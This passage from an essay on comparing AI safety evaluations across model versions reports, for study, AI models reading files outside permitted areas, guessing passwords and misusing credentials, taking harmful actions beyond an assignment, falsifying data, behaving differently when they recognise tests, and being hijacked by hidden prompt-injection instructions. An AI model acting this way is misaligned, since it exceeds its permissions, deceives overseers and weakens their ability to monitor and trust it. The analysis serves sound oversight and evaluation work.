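A second search can also show that a problem isn't new. Anthropic reports that one of its testing partners caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its permitted area in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its older records and found that the previous version, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test. The partner tested another model, Opus 5, only after fixing the weakness, so Opus 5's clean record doesn't show that it behaves better.

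### When the tests change

Developers have good reason to change a test once nearly every model gets a perfect score, because it can't show further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) uses a harder set of test conversations for this reason. OpenAI drew them from difficult real conversations, focusing on those that its existing models handled poorly. Error rates on the new set are therefore much higher than in ordinary use, and anyone who compared them with rates on the old set might think the models had become less safe. OpenAI avoided this by also giving the previous models' results on the new set.

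Retesting old models doesn't always make a comparison fair. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 1% of conversations, but not the same ones. A test built from the old model's failures will make the new model look much safer. Any such bias should have helped GPT-5.1, yet it did slightly worse than its predecessors in several categories. Those declines therefore deserve to be taken seriously. The same bias probably exaggerates some of Astra's improvements, because OpenAI tested it partly with prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

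OpenAI also ran A/B tests of GPT-5.1, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. On emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test conversations but clearly better with actual users. Both results could be correct, because the hard test covers extreme conversations and the A/B test mostly covers ordinary ones.

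A more realistic test can lower the count even for models that haven't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a revision of a free auditing tool in which one AI model plays the user in invented scenarios and other models grade the responses. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, so Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to make them more believable. With these changes, several of the ten models tested took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models missed them.

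Petri 2.0 also adds 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran every model in its new comparison, including some older ones, on all 181. It warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios could bring out a particular behaviour.

The larger audit that Anthropic uses for its own system cards has grown too. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its method in April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios. By September the audit had about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios, and new measures of whether models try to escape from their test environment. Anthropic also ran the September version on three earlier models. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 had also behaved better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's July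 audit, so its lead over them doesn't seem to depend on the latest changes.

Sometimes a new test does change the ranking. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, measures how often it can hijack a coding agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. In the September card, Anthropic gives results for Gray Swan's earlier attack program and a stronger one, both on the same 40 scenarios and without the additional safeguards that look for such attacks.

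| Share of attacks that succeeded | Earlier program | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on both tests. But if Anthropic had tested Fable 5 only with the earlier program and Fable 5.1 only with the stronger one, the attack success rate would have appeared to rise from 10% to 57%. Opus 5 went from second best to worst between the two tests, so no single factor could convert the old scores to new ones. The results also depend on which model answers. Anthropic's safety filters passed many of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the table got through that older model.

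Changes in the tasks can affect the recorded rate as much as changes in the test. During training, a fixed classifier flagged cases in which models used or sought passwords and other credentials that they shouldn't have. On a set of training tasks that all recent models shared, it never flagged Mythos 5.1, and it flagged each of the others in less than 0.01% of cases. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%.

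Anthropic built a separate test with login screens and found that all its released models tried to guess the password every time. Mythos 5.1's tendency to misuse credentials was therefore not new, although someone who saw only the 0.43% might conclude that it had become much stronger. New training tasks may have strengthened it, since some showed a login screen without providing a password, which rewarded guessing.

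Some results can't be compared with those of an earlier model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, designed a new test in which Astra had to solve a difficult security problem and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra took harmful actions beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI's card gives no figures for an older model on this test, so the result is worrying in itself but doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than its predecessor. OpenAI did make such comparisons possible for some of its own tests. When it updated them less than three weeks after Astra's release, it published new results for Astra too.

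A test can also start to measure something different because the models have changed. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, their system card reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had internally recognised a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A change in the audit's misbehaviour scores could therefore reflect a change in how often models recognise the test. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

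### Astra and its predecessor on the same tasks

Flags from ordinary use are hard to compare between models because people often give a newer model different work. For the Astra card, OpenAI therefore took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each conversation from the same point. An AI model simulated the responses of the tools they used, and the same monitor graded both models.

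The monitor gave Sol 73 flags at level 3 and Astra 34, a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be from 30% to 69%. Astra received more flags than Sol for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the simulation. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task where either model mentioned this, the reduction was 57%. Openly stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the difference, though unstated suspicion still could.

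The comparison is also valid only if the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the number of flags may have fallen because misbehaviour became harder to detect. This would explain the whole reduction only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were about half its rate for Sol.

Evidence that doesn't depend on this monitor also favours Astra. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. However, Apollo considers the low rates it found for Astra weak evidence of how Astra behaves in general, because it had only a few days to test and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

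OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of Astra's internal work with tools, including training, and is adding similar monitoring for customers' use. As a result, it may soon report many more flags for Astra even if the model really does misbehave half as often.

### When careful companies look worse

Suppose two AI companies each have 100 serious cases of misbehaviour a year. The first monitors its agents thoroughly, finds 80 cases and stops 60 before they do harm. The second finds 10 and stops 8. If both publish what they find, the first looks eight times as dangerous, even though 40 of its cases do harm, compared with 92 at the second. The first company would have an incentive to monitor less thoroughly or publish less, much like a hospital that risks a penalty for finding more blood clots.

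Anthropic has attracted bad publicity by disclosing its own failures. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes its internal monitoring in detail and includes a section on the monitoring's limitations. The report also discloses that for almost a year Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on some internal use of its models. The Next Web covered this under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was real and the criticism may be fair, but a competitor with the same lapse and no such report would have avoided the headline.

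Other readers credited Anthropic for its openness. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but thought moderately better of the company after reading them, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. Outsiders can't easily check that assumption. A company could earn a reputation for honesty by publishing many minor failures while withholding a major one.

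A company can also cite "better detection" whenever its count rises, and credit better models whenever it falls. An explanation that fits every possible result deserves little weight, as the early response to the death figures at Mid Staffordshire showed.

An AI company can usually test this excuse more easily than a hospital can. If it has kept its old records, it can run the new monitor on a sample of them within days and publish both counts. In the earlier example, a company that blamed a rise from 20 flags to 60 on its new monitor would be right if that monitor also flagged 60 of the old tasks, and mostly wrong if it flagged 25. Privacy rules may have forced some companies to delete old records, but a company that has them and offers the excuse without running the test should get little benefit of the doubt.

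Disclosure rules can reduce the advantage companies gain by not reporting incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for other reports, modelled on aviation's. Anonymity would let companies share minor failures without harming their reputations, but it would prevent outsiders from comparing companies. A company that barely monitors its agents would have little to disclose, as with the new legal duties to report, so the rules could also require companies to publish how much activity they monitor and what share of planted cases they catch.

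Outside reviewers could check those figures if they had enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to block or redact their review, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but can't discover cases that the monitor missed. They could find such cases if the company let them plant their own test cases and read a random sample of flagged and unflagged records. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.
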